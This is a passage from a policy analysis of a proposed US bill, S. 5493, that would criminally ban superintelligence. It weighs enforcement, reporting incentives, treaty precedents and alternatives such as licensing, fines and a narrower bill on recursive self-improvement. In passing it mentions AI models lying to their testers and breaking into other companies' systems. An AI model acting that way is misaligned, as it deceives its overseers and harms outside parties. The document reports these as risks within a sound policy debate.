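Moving the hardware would be harder. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A team that left would need a new supply of advanced chips, which the United States could restrict through export controls. The ban would probably also apply to investors in the United States who sent the team money. In the short term, the ban could slow American developers more than it helped their foreign competitors.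 The American advantage in hardware would shrink as other countries built more data centres and made better chips.

The sponsors' longer-term answer is an international agreement. Sanders often cites the arms talks between Reagan and Gorbachev, but their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is an awkward precedent for S. 5493. Both countries agreed to destroy these missiles and let each other inspect the results. The bill would have the United States give up superintelligence first and negotiate afterwards.

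Biological weapons are a closer precedent for acting first. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international treaty banning them followed in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. An American ban might therefore help produce an agreement on AI, but it would need strong verification.

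Some people who want tighter controls on AI prioritize verification. Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call.

### Hiding dangerous results

A large American company would find it hard to hide a data centre, but it could easily stop writing down what it learns about its models. If an engineer found that a new model had lied to its testers, a written report would warn colleagues, but it would also be evidence that the engineer knew the model had a banned trait. The company's lawyers might advise staff to discuss such results only by phone, or to run fewer tests.

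The recklessness standard would only partly solve this problem, because staff who never received a warning might still avoid conviction. Companies might also stop publishing risk reports or inviting outside evaluators such as METR, because prosecutors could use the findings.

Aviation shows how much fear of punishment can discourage reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people from punishment if they reported promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence. The controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. Many of these probably concerned minor problems, but such reports can reveal a pattern before an accident happens.

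Congress could write similar protection into S. 5493, for example by giving immunity to anyone who reported a banned trait within three days and stopped using the model. Deliberate violations would remain crimes. No report on the bill mentions such a provision. Without one, the threat of prison could make violations harder to detect. The evidence above suggests that this would weaken deterrence more than a long sentence could strengthen it.

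### Punishing before harm

Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. Marcus similarly complains that the bill focuses on hypothetical future risks and leaves out current ones.

Supporters can reply that the law often punishes dangerous conduct before anyone gets hurt. A drunk driver who reaches home safely has still committed a crime. Waiting for harm makes even less sense when the harm might be human extinction, which is irreversible and would leave no court to try anyone.

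However, governments have decades of data on how alcohol affects driving, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Also, the maximum penalty for a first drunk-driving offence that hurts nobody is normally months in jail. The comparison therefore supports banning some dangerous systems in advance, but does little to support a 20-year maximum sentence for a reckless developer whose model never harmed anyone.

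The claim that the risks are purely hypothetical has weakened. In December 2025, *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (Castro, 2025) described current AI systems as powerful tools, not autonomous threats. Companies have since acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Marcus was also responding to the sponsors' summary. The bill text, released 20 days later, puts more emphasis on abilities that already matter, such as hacking and help with biological weapons.

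Marcus also considers the bill naive about how hard AI is to measure and warns that "authoritarians" could manipulate its rules. Criminal penalties would make such abuse more serious, since an administration could investigate the staff of a company that had criticized it and ignore similar models at other companies. Juries would offer some protection, but even a prosecution that ended in acquittal could ruin a small company.

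### Alternatives to the 20-year penalty

Most critics of the bill want some regulation. Castro favours incident monitoring and audits, and Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) recommends focusing on regulation and security instead of a ban. Several members of Congress have proposed alternatives.

| Proposal | Main restriction | Reported penalty |
|---|---|---|
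| S. 5493 | Permanent ban on superintelligence, ban on precursor systems, and a pause on advanced AI followed by federal approval | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Temporary ban on self-improving AI, and federal licences to train and deploy models | Criminal penalties, with no sentence length reported |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compliance with a federal testing programme before deployment | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
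| Casar's skinny bill | Restriction on recursive self-improvement | None reported |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None, because its guidelines are voluntary | None reported |

#### Approval in advance

Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. It would let developers build more capable general systems only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they could control the systems. Marcus prefers this to a permanent ban because having a difficult standard to meet would give companies a reason to invest in safety.

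A licensing law would also make criminal cases simpler. Prosecutors enforcing the precursor ban must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model has a dangerous trait. If developers instead had to persuade a regulator that a model is safe, prosecutors would need to prove only that the developer went ahead without a licence. S. 5493 already includes approval before public release, but a developer with a banned model could not get a licence to keep it.

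The weakness of this approach is that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate control of a superintelligence with high assurance. A strict regulator might therefore never approve one, which would amount to a ban. The other risk is that a weak regulator would approve one because it had passed every available test, even though those tests can't provide that assurance.

Khanna's bill combines an approval requirement with narrower crimes. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC's account of a summary, reports criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for people who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorised system. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban on self-improving AI as temporary. The bill's wording has not been checked.

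An engineer can tell whether they are switching off a log much more easily than whether a model's traits "could lead to" superintelligence. Khanna would also place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory, who would report directly to a new agency. If the auditors had enough access, they would make detection of violations much more likely, an approach that research on deterrence supports. The bill would also require extensive liability insurance, which could make companies pay for ordinary risks in advance, although no insurer could cover a $100 trillion catastrophe.

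#### Civil fines

A civil fine is easier to impose than a prison sentence because the standard of proof is lower. Congress can also require companies to pay for violations they did not know about. Regulators could therefore punish more violations, including small ones such as filing plans late, without threatening anyone with prison.

Fines would work well for enforcing reporting and testing duties. They are less convincing as the only penalty for deliberately building superintelligence, because an executive might expect the shareholders to pay them.

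#### The skinny bill

Casar's skinny bill would drop most of S. 5493 and target recursive self-improvement. In the November interview quoted by Reason, Casar said Congress could not let it continue unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". The restriction might therefore be temporary, unlike the permanent ban in S. 5493.

Casar attached no prison term, fine or other penalty to the idea in the remarks that Reason quoted. The full interview has not been checked for penalties, so it is unclear whether a skinny bill would keep the 20-year maximum from S. 5493.

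A narrower bill would spare many people whom the precursor ban might cover, such as a safety researcher studying a small deceptive model. But recursive self-improvement would happen mostly inside companies, using models the public had never seen. If the narrower bill left out the new department, the government would need another way to monitor that work, such as Khanna's resident auditors. Otherwise, enforcement would depend largely on employees reporting violations, even with a 20-year maximum sentence.
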